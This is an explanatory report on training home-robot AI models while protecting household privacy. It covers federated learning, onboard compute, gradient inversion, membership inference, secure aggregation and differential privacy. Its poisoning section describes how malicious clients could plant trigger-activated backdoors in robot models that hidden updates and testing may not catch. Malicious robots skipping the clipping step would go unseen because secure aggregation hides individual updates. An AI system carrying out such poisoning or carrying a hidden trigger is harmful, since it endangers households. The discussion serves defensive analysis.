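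If calibration is the problem, engineers could correct much of it before training. Each robot could move to a known pose, measure how far its readings are off and subtract the error, without sending any recordings. Training on changes in angle instead of target angles would also help. If an arm's readings are off by a constant δ, a movement from *x* to *y* appears as (*y* + δ) − (*x* + δ) = *y* − *x*, so the error cancels. The model would still receive shifted readings of the arm's current position, so those would need correcting too.

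Li and colleagues offer some indirect support for this idea. They trained SmolVLA on recordings from four different kinds of robot, one per client, with every action expressed as the position and orientation of the robot's hand. Although the arms were very different, the model trained with plain averaging predicted the recorded movements with an error only 4.3% larger than that of the centrally trained model. Their own method reduced this gap to 1.3%. But predicting recorded movements is easier than completing a task, and Bou Betran and colleagues found that models with lower prediction errors do not always succeed more often.

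The single-arm tests suggest that calibration is not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues used one arm, so calibration could not differ between clients, yet plain averaging succeeded at stacking in 62.5% of trials and centralized training in 92.5%. This 30-point gap is larger than either of the gaps in Duan and colleagues' experiment, which also tested stacking. The comparison is imperfect because SmolVLA has much less pretraining than π0.5. Still, Li and colleagues' result shows that averaging can reduce success on a precise task even when every client has the same arm.

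Calibration may not fully explain the difference in wrist angles either. A cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so two operators could grip it equally well with wrist angles about 90 degrees apart. Resetting the arms' zero points would not remove that difference.

The centralized model was trained on the same uncorrected recordings and still succeeded about 70% of the time. Poor calibration therefore seems to hurt averaging more than pooling, and the gap probably comes from both the calibration and the averaging. Correcting the arms first and then training both ways again would help separate the two causes, but Duan and colleagues do not report doing this. If the correction closed the gap, a maker could fix the problem by calibrating arms at the factory. Otherwise, the next step would be to try a method like Li and colleagues' at several sites.

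Joint angle readings would probably be more consistent across home robots from one factory than across a collection of cheap arms, at least when the robots are new. Wear and repairs could make the readings less consistent later.

### Learning from failures and corrections

The federated studies described here trained models on demonstrations, not on the robots' own attempts. The failure-matching method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* would be hard to federate, because the server would have no recordings to search. Robots could perhaps exchange compact descriptions of their failures and search their own recordings for matches, but this would reveal something about each home, and its effect on the robots' success rate is unknown.

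Averaging may also weaken behavior that few robots have learned. If 10,000 homes contribute equal amounts of data, each home's update has a weight of 1/10,000. If only one robot has learned to stop when a child reaches into the dishwasher, averaging almost erases that update's effect on the shared model. Pooling also dilutes a rare recording, but a robot maker that has the recording can find it and train on it more often.

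Subbaraju, Zaland and Bhuyan (2026), in *When Human Corrections Travel*, argue that sharing a correction between robots can be dangerous. In their example, a person and a robot hold a panel together while fitting it into place. A correction that teaches good timing on one robot could make another, with a different gripper, let go too early. An update could therefore raise the fleet's average success while making a particular robot less safe. This is a position paper without experiments, but the unequal performance of the physical arms makes the concern reasonable.

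They propose that each receiving robot compare a new model with its current one, in simulation and where appropriate in supervised trials, and reject the update if it reduces safety. They also propose reporting results for the worst-affected robot alongside the average. A factory could run such trials overnight, but a home has no supervisor, so the maker would have to test new models on a range of its own robots first and give customers' robots a way to return to the previous version.

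## Can robots train on their own hardware?

The largest computers sold for robots have enough memory to train part of a VLA, and possibly all of one. But a robot that runs a model may never train it. Even the clients in Duan and colleagues' federated experiments trained on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. The results show what happens when sites keep their data apart, but not whether a computer in someone's home could do the training.

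### Running a model on the robot

To run a model, a computer only has to calculate the next movements from the current images. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, compared how well different computers do this. A pair of small robot arms running π0.5 had 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape from one arm to the other and put it in a box, and made 20 attempts with each computer.

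| Computer | Time to calculate movements | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A100, in a data center | 60 milliseconds | 80% |
| Jetson Thor, for robots | 144 milliseconds | 80% |
| Jetson AGX Orin, for robots | 440 milliseconds | 30% |

The Orin failed because the arms ran out of movements before it had the next ones ready. This made them stop and start, and they dropped the tape or missed it.

A robot that also maps rooms, plans and avoids obstacles needs about 50 GB of memory for all its software. That is too much for the 32 GB Orin but fits easily in the Thor's 128 GB. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor*, an NVIDIA tutorial, cuts π0.5's running time on the Thor from 132 milliseconds to 49 by storing numbers with fewer bits. That is faster than the A100's time in the table, although the setups differed and similar methods would speed up an A100 too.

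Battery life is a harder problem. Pohland and colleagues made their estimate for Stretch 3, a $25,000 mobile robot with a 216 watt-hour battery, whose sensors and motors draw 30 watts. With a 6-watt computer that only passes data to a server, the battery lasts 216 / (30 + 6) = 6 hours. With a Thor instead, which draws between 40 and 130 watts according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available*, it would last between 1.4 and 3.1 hours. For other robots, *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports a loss of operating time of up to 45%, and *ROSA* (2026) reports a loss of up to roughly half for Figure 02, Figure's previous humanoid.

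Makers therefore have a practical reason to run models on servers, even though doing so reduces privacy. The gain in speed varies. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management* found servers up to three times as fast as a Thor, but in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) a remote server averaged 196 milliseconds and a Thor averaged 204, with fewer delays on the Thor. A server in the same building would save just as much battery power and keep the pictures at home.

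### Where Google's on-device model learned

In June 2025, Google DeepMind launched Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that runs on the robot without a network. Developers could teach it a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations, according to Parada, in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*. Its successor, On-Device 2, came out in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that On-Device 2 adapts to a new kind of two-armed robot within a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples.

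*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a Google DeepMind model card, reports that the new model's success rate on a robot called Dexmate rises from 24.4% to 75.6% as the hours of data per task increase, while the first version's rises only from 13.3% to 33.3%. On the cheap SO-101 arm, the new model reaches 53.3%.

Google trained On-Device 2 on its Tensor Processing Units, the chips in its data centers. It does not specify where developers run the later adaptation. "On-device" describes where the finished model runs, so it doesn't imply that the robot learns at home. Smaller developers split the work the same way. Seeed Studio's *为 reBot Arm 微调 GR00T N1.7 并部署到 Jetson Thor*, a Chinese tutorial, trains NVIDIA's GR00T model on a separate server before copying it to a Jetson Thor.

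### Does training fit in memory?

Duan and colleagues' full update for π0.5 contains 3.62 billion parameters (they give the model's size elsewhere as 3.2 billion). With Adam, a standard training method, and a common mix of number formats, each parameter needs about 16 bytes:

- 2 for the parameter
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 for two running averages that Adam uses to set the size of each change

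Full training therefore needs 3.62 billion × 16 bytes, or about 58 GB. With LoRA, the original parameters stay fixed and need only 2 bytes each, while the 0.12 billion added ones need all 16:

3.62 × 2 + 0.12 × 16 ≈ 9 GB.

Both sums leave out activations, the intermediate results a computer stores to calculate the gradients. These grow with the batch size, the number of examples it processes at once, and can take up more memory than everything else. Physical Intelligence recommends more than 22.5 GB for LoRA on its models and more than 70 GB for full training. RoboTwin, a simulation platform for two-armed robots, lists 46 GB for LoRA and 100 GB for full training on models of the same family, with batches of 32. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025), LoRA training of a 7-billion-parameter model took 63 GB with batches of only eight. The 9 GB figure is therefore a minimum, and real training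 needs several times as much.

The table applies the recommendations for Physical Intelligence's models to computers that a maker might put in a robot or a home. The judgments cover memory, not speed.

| Computer | Memory | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin, in the robot | 32 GB | Small batches only | No |
| Jetson Thor T4000, in the robot | 64 GB | Yes | No |
| Jetson Thor T5000, in the robot | 128 GB | Yes | Probably |
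| RTX 5090 card, in a workstation | 32 GB | Small batches only | No |
| DGX Spark, on a desk | 128 GB | Yes | Probably |

The memory figure for the T4000 comes from CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000* (2025), and the figure for the RTX 5090 comes from *FlashRT-PAI* (2026). The T5000 cost $2,999 at launch, 15% of the price of 1X's NEO. A maker that only wants to run a model has little reason to pay for so much memory, and cheaper hardware quickly limits what can be trained. In *Per-Group Error, Not Total MSE* (2026), a 24 GB card could train only π0.5's action head, about a tenth of the model, because full training did not fit in memory and LoRA did not work with the version available.

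### A night on the charger

It makes sense for a robot to train while it charges, because it isn't using its memory for work and the battery doesn't have to supply the power. A Thor drawing 130 watts would empty Stretch 3's battery in an hour and 40 minutes, but eight hours of training on wall power would use only about one kilowatt-hour.

In Arm's *Fine-tune SmolVLA for an SO-101 pick-and-place task*, 20,000 training steps on a DGX Spark took about 30 hours, or 5.4 seconds each. Duan and colleagues' clients trained for 250 steps per round, which would take 22 minutes at that speed. If training time grows in proportion to model size, π0.5 would need about three hours per round. This is a rough guess, since the batches may differ and Arm didn't train the part of SmolVLA that processes images.

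A three-hour round fits into a night, but at one round a night, the 100 rounds in Duan and colleagues' standard schedule would take more than three months. Two rounds a night would halve that, if enough of the other robots were also on their chargers.

A separate training box in the home could work during the day as well. *TTT-Parkour* (2026) uses this arrangement for a humanoid that climbs over obstacles. The researchers capture and reconstruct the scene, train the robot's software on an RTX 5090 workstation with 4,096 simulated robots, and copy it to a much smaller computer on the real robot. The onboard computer does no further training. The software controls movement over terrain and is far simpler than a VLA. A reconstructed scene of a home would be a detailed map of it, so the box would need protection from intruders even if it never uploaded anything.

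### Updates can be bigger than video

Training at home does not necessarily reduce the amount of data the home uploads. Suppose the internet connection uploads 20 megabits a second, the robot's three cameras each produce 5 megabits of compressed video a second, and each parameter in an update takes 2 bytes.

| Upload | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One full update | 7.24 GB | 48 minutes |
| One LoRA update | 0.24 GB | 96 seconds |
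| 100 full updates | 724 GB | 80 hours |
| 100 LoRA updates | 24 GB | 2.7 hours |
| Four hours of video | 27 GB | 3 hours |

Federated learning with the full model would send almost 27 times as much data as four hours of video. The video estimate isn't unusually low. Pohland and colleagues compressed three lower-resolution streams to a total of 12 or 6.5 megabits a second, though the robot succeeded somewhat less often when it worked from the compressed images.

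About 107 hours of video contain as much data as the 100 full updates, so a robot that recorded four hours a day would pass that amount within a month. For LoRA updates, the equivalent is just over three and a half hours of video. Clients also have to download the new shared model in every round, which roughly doubles the traffic. LoRA is therefore the realistic choice for most homes. The number of bytes is a poor guide to privacy, since one small photograph can show a whole bedroom.

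### Work that people do in the laboratory

Training at home also requires a way to judge whether the robot did the job properly, which a faster computer would not provide. In the fleet experiments, human operators labeled each attempt, and an operator also judged every real trial in Duan and colleagues' study. Owners asked to do this on a phone would probably tire of it. Another model could judge the robot's video instead. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google model that plans tasks and tracks their progress, can recognize when a task begins and ends. But Google offers it through an online service, so using it as the judge would presumably mean sending the video to Google. Keeping the video in the home would require a judge that runs there too.

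The judge's mistakes would matter more as the robot improved. Suppose a robot succeeds at 950 of 1,000 loads of dishes, and the judge is right 95% of the time. The judge will correctly report about 48 of the 50 failures, but also report about 48 of the successes as failures. Half the reported failures would be false alarms, and training on them could teach the robot to avoid good movements.

Resets are a smaller problem if the robot learns only from ordinary work, because the family will dirty the dishes again by the next day. But the robot then can't practice the same load 50 times. Simulated robots can, as in *TTT-Parkour*, but cutlery and wet plates are difficult to simulate. Even for colored cubes, Duan and colleagues' centrally trained model succeeded about five times as often on the real arms as in a simulation calibrated to one of the sites. The simulation ranked the two training methods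 correctly but predicted their success rates poorly.

Finding out why a robot fails may be the hardest task without recordings. Duan and colleagues discovered their federated robot's poor grip by looking at recorded trials, and the mismatch in wrist angles by comparing data from all the sites. Without the recordings and shared data, they would have known that the robots were failing but not why. Training error could not have told them, since it fell from 0.103 to 0.018 in Arm's run, yet the tutorial warns that such figures do not measure success at the physical task.

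Robots could send summaries instead. The average wrist angle from each site would have shown the calibration difference without any images. But engineers have to know what to summarize, and a summary of joint angles would not reveal that a robot mistakes a glass door for an opening. To investigate a fault like that, they would need to reproduce it in a test home or ask an owner for one short clip.

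Testing is easier to keep out of customers' homes. In federated learning, the maker still receives the combined model and can test it on its own robots before release. Google DeepMind tested On-Device 2 on particular robot bodies, tracking collisions, movement quality and behavior in unfamiliar conditions. Most of that work involved stationary two-armed robots, and Google places mobile robots outside the scope. It recommends separate controllers to prevent collisions and limit force, which would also offer some protection against a bad update.

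The number of trials limits what any such test can prove. If a robot completes *n* trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Sixty accident-free trials therefore rule out only rates above about 5%. To rule out a rate of one accident in 1,000 tasks, a maker would need about 3,000 accident-free trials, and would have to repeat them after any update that substantially changed the robot's behavior.

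### Learning that never leaves the home

A robot that learns only locally could pick up how one family folds its towels or how hard to pull a drawer that sticks. It would have less to gain on ordinary chores because, judging by π0.5's results, recordings of the actual rooms help little with those.

A robot that trained only on its own data would also learn slowly. At one dishwasher load a day, it would need about seven weeks to collect 50 examples and more than six months to collect 200. The examples would also have to be good. A remote worker could supply them by teleoperation, but that would send live video out of the home. To avoid this, the owner would have to guide the robot, or the robot would have to learn from its own successes. If it found a way to free a jammed rack, robots in other homes would not benefit.

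Local learning also makes testing harder. Ten thousand homes would end up with 10,000 different models, and no maker could give each one even 60 supervised trials. The robot could run its new model on old recordings overnight, without moving, and reject it if the model's outputs differed wildly from the previous version's. That would catch large errors but not a slightly weaker grip on a wineglass. LoRA makes a bad update easy to undo, because the robot can discard the added parameters and go back to the model its maker tested.

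## What do model updates reveal, and what does hiding it cost?

Federated learning keeps a robot's recordings at home, but the robot still sends out model updates, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct images from them. Researchers have done this with small batches of photographs, though nobody seems to have done it with a vision-language-action (VLA) model. A maker can use cryptography to hide individual updates and add noise to limit what their sum reveals. The noise reduces model accuracy most for small fleets, and the cryptography makes sabotage harder to detect.

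### How a picture gets into an update

The simplest possible model is a single artificial neuron with one weight for each pixel of an image. The gradient for its weights is the image multiplied by one number, which depends on the error, so the update is a dimmed copy of the image. If the client trains on two images at once, the server receives two dimmed images laid on top of each other.

A real model has many layers, so an attacker usually has to search for the picture. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, describe this search, called gradient inversion, as an optimization problem. The attacker knows the model's parameters θ and the gradient *g* that the client sent. Starting from random noise, software adjusts an invented image *x* and label *y* to minimize

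‖∇L(*x*, *y*; θ) − *g*‖²,

where L is the training error and ∇L is the gradient that the invented example would produce. If the two gradients match closely, the invented image may resemble the real one.

The reconstructed image may also look quite different from the original, because several images can produce almost the same gradient. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) found reconstructions whose gradients matched even though patches of the picture were in the wrong places. Some attackers therefore use an image generator trained on similar photographs, which limits the search to realistic pictures.

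### What researchers have recovered

Badiya and colleagues' experiment is fairly close to what a robot maker might do. Their clients used LoRA to train a vision transformer, the type of network that many VLAs use to process images. A LoRA update gives an attacker less information because it covers fewer parameters. To compensate, the researchers had the server add trainable parameters that record where each patch of an image belongs. These made the model slightly more accurate, so a client would have little reason to object. A robot maker could add similar parameters because it designs its own model.

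The table shows how well this attack worked, with the study's signal-to-noise ratios converted into a typical pixel error as a share of the full brightness range. For comparison, a plain gray rectangle would have an error of roughly 25% on an ordinary photograph.

| Images behind the update | Size in pixels | Local steps | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 face | 128 × 128 | 1 | 11% |
| 1 face | 64 × 64 | 1 | 8% |
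| 4 faces | 64 × 64 | 1 | 14% |
| 16 faces | 64 × 64 | 1 | 23% |
| 32 faces | 64 × 64 | 1 | 25% |
| 16 everyday images | 32 × 32 | 2 to 8 | 21–22% |

The reconstruction of a single face was recognizable, but with 16 images the average reconstruction was little better than the gray rectangle. Some of the 16 reconstructions may still have been good.

Researchers disagree about how serious this risk is. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable" on modern image models, even from an update based on one image. They also tested three object detectors, which are more like a robot's vision system than photo classifiers are. All three resisted reconstruction under normal training, but one became vulnerable when clients trained it in an unusual mode. The study excluded attackers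 who use a trained image generator or tamper with the model, so its result doesn't contradict Badiya and colleagues'.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their software recovers an image exactly, subtracts its contribution from the gradient, and can then often isolate another. It recovered 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 just by observing honest training. The attack works only if the client takes a single training step per update and the first layer connects every pixel to every neuron. VLAs generally process images in patches, and their clients would take many steps between updates.

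In Duan and colleagues' federated robot experiments, each client took 250 steps per round, far more than the eight that Badiya and colleagues tested. An attacker would also have to deal with several camera views, joint positions, an instruction and a series of movements. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that standard attacks can produce physically impossible combinations of observations and movements. That makes a naive attack fail, but an attacker who ruled out such combinations could narrow the search.

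Home recordings might also be easier to attack than photo collections in one respect, because thousands of frames from one kitchen show the same cupboards and window. Averaging those frames might blur the people but leave a reasonable picture of the room, whereas mixing the 32 faces in a batch hides each one because they belong to different people. Nobody appears to have tested this, and testing it would be more useful for home robots than another attack on unrelated photographs.

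The risk is greater if the server tampers with the model it sends out. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious server can recover rows of numbers exactly and verify that they are right. Verification matters for joint angles because a person can't judge whether a list of angles is plausible by looking at it, as they could with a reconstructed image of a kitchen. The attack also requires a suitable first layer and single-step updates.

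An attacker who controls the server can even choose what kind of images to look for. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a method called Geminio, in which the attacker types a phrase such as "human faces" and the altered model makes matching images dominate the update. Clients do have some defense. In a test of a different attack, the model's accuracy on the client's own data dropped sharply when the tampered version arrived. A robot could check for such a drop by testing each new model on its old recordings before training, although a more careful attacker might avoid causing one.

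### What the finished model gives away

Even if nobody sees an update, the trained model can reveal something about its training data. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular recording was in the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such attacks on VLAs trained with half of the demonstrations from each of four simulated task collections.

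One attack needs no access to the model's internals. The attacker gives the model the images and instruction from one moment of a recording, then compares the model's output with the recorded movement. Models tend to reproduce movements from their training data more closely than other movements. Given one moment from the training data and one from the half not used for training, the attack identified the training moment 92% of the time for the OpenVLA model and 97% for π0-fast. With complete demonstrations, it was almost perfect for OpenVLA.

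For OpenVLA, the smoothness of the model's movements was enough to identify complete training demonstrations 99.9% of the time. The same method worked poorly on π0-fast, with a 61% success rate. Peng and colleagues also found strong leakage from π0.5, the model Duan and colleagues used in their experiments.

These attackers already had the recordings they were testing. A stranger couldn't use the method to learn about a kitchen they had no recording of, but someone with a leaked clip could check whether a maker had trained on it, and an owner who had opted out could do the same with their own recordings.

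The training conditions also made memorization unusually likely. For one task collection, OpenVLA's training processed 3.2 million examples drawn from only 216 demonstrations. A shared model for thousands of homes would probably be trained on each recording far less often and memorize less of it. Still, the leak appeared early in training, as the comparison attack's success rate rose from 50%, which is chance, to 80% in the first 1,000 steps.

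Defenses that made the robot's movements less exact also made it worse at its tasks. The best compromise was to switch off random parts of the network while it ran, which lowered the attack's success rate to 72% and the robot's task success rate from about 70% to 67%.

A personalized model can reveal a user's preferences even without any recordings. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm that has learned to make someone's preferred dinners. Anyone who can run the model can learn those preferences by watching what the robot makes. The paper proposes giving each user a secret key that transforms the model's weights. With the wrong key, the robot returns to its ordinary behavior. This would do little to protect the user's preferences from a maker that kept a copy of the key.

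Some federated methods would give the maker many such models. If ROBOFL's clients were homes, the separate experts on its server would amount to a small model of how the robot behaves in each home. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that updates may leak information and claim no formal privacy protection.

### Adding updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of many updates but not any individual update. Suppose three homes want to send the numbers 5, 2 and −1, which add up to 6. Each pair of homes agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One home adds the mask to its number, and the other subtracts it from its own.

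| Home | Update | Mask shared by A and B (40) | Mask shared by A and C (13) | Mask shared by B and C (25) | Sent to server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 | +13 | | 58 |
| B | 2 | −40 | | +25 | −13 |
| C | −1 | | −13 | −25 | −39 |

The server adds 58, −13 and −39 and gets 6, because every mask cancels. It learns nothing useful about home A from the 58. In practice, the homes do this for every parameter, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit so that each masked number looks completely random.

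If home C loses its connection before sending anything, A and B's numbers add up to 45 instead of 7 because two masks remain in the sum. Practical protocols prepare for this by splitting the secrets used to generate the masks among the other homes. If enough of those homes contribute their pieces, the server can remove the remaining masks.

Masking makes updates larger because each masked number needs enough bits to hold the sum, and a sum of 10,000 numbers needs up to 14 more bits than each number in it. If every parameter normally takes 16 bits, the 0.24-gigabyte LoRA update for π0.5 grows to about 0.45 gigabytes. The robot can't compress the update after masking, because random numbers don't compress.

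A sum of updates can still reveal a home's data if few other homes contribute to it. With only three homes, A, B and C, the sum resembles an update from one client with a somewhat larger batch. If the server secretly controls B and C, it can subtract their updates and read A's. Badiya and colleagues report faithful reconstructions even under secure aggregation. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone doesn't prevent membership inference, so engineers usually combine it with differential privacy.

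### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one participant can affect the result. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections of data that are identical except that one includes a particular home and the other doesn't. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

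A small ε means that training with or without your home's data produces nearly the same range of models. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that your home took part. Ignoring δ, seeing the trained model can raise that to at most 62% when ε is 0.5 and 73% when it is 1. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, so the formula guarantees almost no protection, although real attacks may be much less successful than it allows.

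To achieve this in federated learning, each client first limits the size of its update, which is called clipping. The size is measured by the norm, the square root of the sum of the update's squared values. If the norm is larger than a limit *C*, the client scales the whole update down until its norm equals *C*. Random noise with a standard deviation of *z* × *C*, where *z* is the noise multiplier, is then added to every parameter of the sum of the clipped updates. The server divides the result by the number of homes.

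Clipping alone is a poor defense. Badiya and colleagues scored the similarity between real and reconstructed images, with 1 meaning identical. Their attack scored 0.79 without protection, 0.77 with clipping, and 0.03 with strong noise. The same kind of noise reduced the model's accuracy. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested an alternative that changes the training objective instead of adding noise in the usual way. It preserved accuracy but didn't stop reconstruction.

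The homes can add the noise themselves, so owners don't have to trust the maker to do it. Each home adds a small share before masking its update. The shares combine to the right amount in the sum, and the server never sees a version without noise. Without secure aggregation, each home would have to add the full amount to protect itself from the server, and the noise in the average of 10,000 updates would be 100 times larger.

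### Why small fleets pay most

Consider LoRA training of π0.5, which has 0.12 billion trained parameters, with both the clipping norm and the noise multiplier set to 1. The noise in the averaged update has a norm of about

√120,000,000 / *n* ≈ 11,000 / *n*,

where *n* is the number of homes in the round. The useful part of the average, the signal, can have a norm of at most 1, because no clipped update exceeds 1.

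| Homes per round | Norm of the noise | Maximum norm of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 1 |

This comparison is rough, and in some ways too pessimistic. The noise points in random directions, many of which may barely affect the robot's behavior. It also partly cancels over time. If every round pushes the model the same way, 100 rounds multiply the signal by 100 but the noise by only 10. A maker can also make the noise ten times smaller by training a hundredth as many parameters.

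In other ways the table is too optimistic. The signal reaches 1 only if all the homes send the same update. If 10,000 updates pointed in unrelated directions, their average would have a norm of about 0.01.

The table also covers only one round, and each round in which a home takes part uses up some of its privacy. When every home joins all *T* rounds, a standard bound gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), with ρ = *T* / (2*z*²).

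With 100 rounds, a noise multiplier *z* of 1 and δ = 0.00001, ε is 98, which is too high to give a useful privacy guarantee. Lowering ε to about 8 requires raising *z* to 7, which increases the noise norm for 10,000 homes from 1.1 to 7.7.

A maker with a million robots could pick 10,000 at random each round, so each robot would take part about once in 100 rounds. The same amount of noise would then give a much stronger privacy guarantee, partly because an attacker wouldn't know which robots had taken part. A maker with 10,000 robots would have to use all of them every round, and one with 100 would have far too few. Companies now selling their first home robots would therefore find differential privacy hardest to use, at the stage when their models most need improvement.

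### Keyboards, language models and one robot

The best-known working example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. By 2023 Google had deployed more than twenty next-word prediction models trained with federated learning and differential privacy, two of which also used secure aggregation. Gboard shows that the combination can work in an ordinary product, but Google had several advantages that robot makers lack. The models had only a few million parameters, and Google could use thousands of phones per round from a pool of many millions. For a model with four million parameters and 10,000 phones, the calculation above gives a noise norm of 0.2 instead of 1.1. Typing, unlike housework, also provides its own labels, since the next word typed shows whether the prediction was right.

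Larger models can be trained with differential privacy. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, found that training with noise follows different rules from ordinary training and worked out how to balance computing power, privacy and performance. Google used this kind of analysis to design VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Tests detected no memorized training text, but the model performed worse than models trained without differential privacy. It was trained on a huge collection of text, so its results are weak evidence of how well data from a few thousand homes could train a robot.

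Only one robot model seems to have been trained with differential privacy, by Liu and colleagues in simulation. Their 16 simulated clients succeeded at 84.8% of tasks without added noise. With a privacy budget of ε = 0.5, success fell to 35.6% when every part of the model got an equal share of the budget, and to 72.7% when the budget was divided by their own method.

They found that some parts of the model tolerate noise much better than others. When they applied a noise multiplier of 4 to one part at a time, the success rate fell by 1.1 percentage points for language, 9.6 for vision and 16 for movement. Their method therefore adds the most noise to the language part, which is encouraging because a robot needs precise movements more than precise wording.

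But the guarantee covers each demonstration separately, and each client had 500. In the simplest calculation, the guarantee for all of a client's demonstrations together weakens to ε = 500 × 0.5 = 250, which is practically no protection. A household would want protection for the whole home, because hundreds of recordings show the same rooms and people. That would need much more noise, which would probably ruin a model trained with only 16 clients. To judge a robot maker's claim of differential privacy, an owner needs to know whether it protects one demonstration or the whole home, as well as how large ε is.

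### Poisoned updates

Hiding updates also protects people who want to damage the model. In a plain average of 1,000 updates, a client can move the shared model by a chosen amount by sending an update 1,000 times that size. The server would easily notice this if it could see individual updates, but secure aggregation shows it only their sum.

The attacker might be an owner who has modified a robot, or an intruder who controls many. If a fault as widespread as the DJI Romo's let an intruder replace the robots' training software, the intruder could send thousands of malicious updates at once.

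Peng and colleagues cite research on attacks called VLA backdoors, which leave a model's ordinary performance almost unchanged and cause bad behavior only when a chosen trigger appears. Liu and colleagues list collisions, excessive torque and unstable grasps among the possible results of malicious movement updates. Researchers disagree somewhat about how likely such attacks are to succeed. Valadi and colleagues cite work in which a small fraction of malicious clients poisoned a shared model, but also a reassessment that found several well-known attacks much weaker under realistic conditions.

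Centralized training is open to poisoning too, because a robot can upload false recordings. But the maker can inspect a suspicious recording, trace it to a robot and remove it. Secure aggregation prevents the maker from doing any of this with an individual update.

Clipping helps because it limits each client's influence. If every update has a norm of at most 1, then 100 malicious homes among 10,000 can move the average by at most 0.01 per round. The limit is hard to enforce on updates the server can't see, because a malicious robot can skip the clipping step. Cryptographic proofs can show that a hidden update is within the limit, but they add computation for every robot, and a small update can still be harmful. Hardware that attests to the software it runs could also help, if outsiders have reason to trust it.

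Another approach is to replace the average with a statistic less sensitive to extremes, such as the median, or middle value. Suppose five homes send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 for one parameter. The average is 20.8, but the median is 1.0. Taking the median normally requires the server to see each update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. It also discards updates from honest homes that differ from the rest, so a rare safety lesson that averaging would only dilute would be lost completely.

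One compromise is to add up updates secretly within groups and take the median of the groups' averages. With 10,000 homes in 100 groups of 100, the server receives 100 sums and no individual updates. But one malicious home can spoil its whole group's average, so 50 malicious homes in different groups could corrupt the median, compared with about 5,000 if the server could see every update. Each sum also hides a home among only 99 others, so the noise needed to protect that home is as large, relative to the sum, as it would be in a fleet of 100.

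The same conflict affects some of the methods that made federated robots more successful. ROBOFL needs each client's update separately. Liu and colleagues' server has to compare vision updates to find clients with similar surroundings, which itself leaks a little information. They use secure aggregation among robots of the same type, but the groups average only four members. A maker can't assume that these methods would keep their success rates if the updates were fully hidden.

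Liu and colleagues propose screening updates for anomalies and enforcing limits on joint movement, speed and torque before a new model reaches the robots. The physical limits are more dependable because they work without access to anyone's update and also guard against honest mistakes. They would stop an arm from swinging too hard, but they would not prevent harmful actions that stay within the limits, such as gently putting a knife within a child's reach.

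Testing the combined model before release would catch an update that makes robots drop plates, but probably not a backdoor triggered by a particular picture on a refrigerator, because the testers would have no reason to include that picture in their tests.

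## Can makers train well while recording less of customers' homes?

Makers can already do this for at least one chore. Sunday, an American company, taught its home robot Memo to fold laundry largely from recordings that people made in other homes. Memo then folded laundry for 20 families without any training on data from their rooms. Instead of using federated learning, a maker that wants to protect its customers can therefore keep training on its own servers but have customers' robots send much less, or get most of its recordings elsewhere. It would still need to learn from robots' failures in real homes, but failures take up only a small part of the day.

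### Sending only the failures

A robot can hold its latest video in a rolling buffer, like a dashboard camera, and overwrite it unless something triggers a save. The trigger could be a sudden loss of pressure at the fingertips, a task that runs too long or the owner saying "stop". The value function in π∗0.6 already estimates the number of steps left in a task, and a jump in that estimate could also trigger a save.

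Suppose a robot works for four hours a day, fails ten times and sends only the 30 seconds around each failure:

(10 × 30) / (4 × 3,600) = 300 / 14,400 ≈ 2.1%.

About 98% of the day's video stays in the home. With three cameras each producing 5 megabits a second, the upload shrinks from 27 gigabytes to about 0.56 gigabytes. A 20-megabit connection could send that in under four minutes instead of three hours.

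The remaining five minutes a day still add up to 30 hours a year, and clips of ten failures in different places could show most of a home in one day. Robots probably fail more often when a child or a dog gets in the way, so the clips may also show more of the family than five minutes chosen at random would.

A robot can't learn the right movement from clips of failures alone. The matching software in *Learning from Fleet Experience* used no more than the last three seconds of a failure, but it also needed recordings of successes for comparison. The maker could record those in its own test homes. Engineers would also want a count of completed tasks, because ten failures in 20 attempts are a much bigger problem than ten in 2,000.

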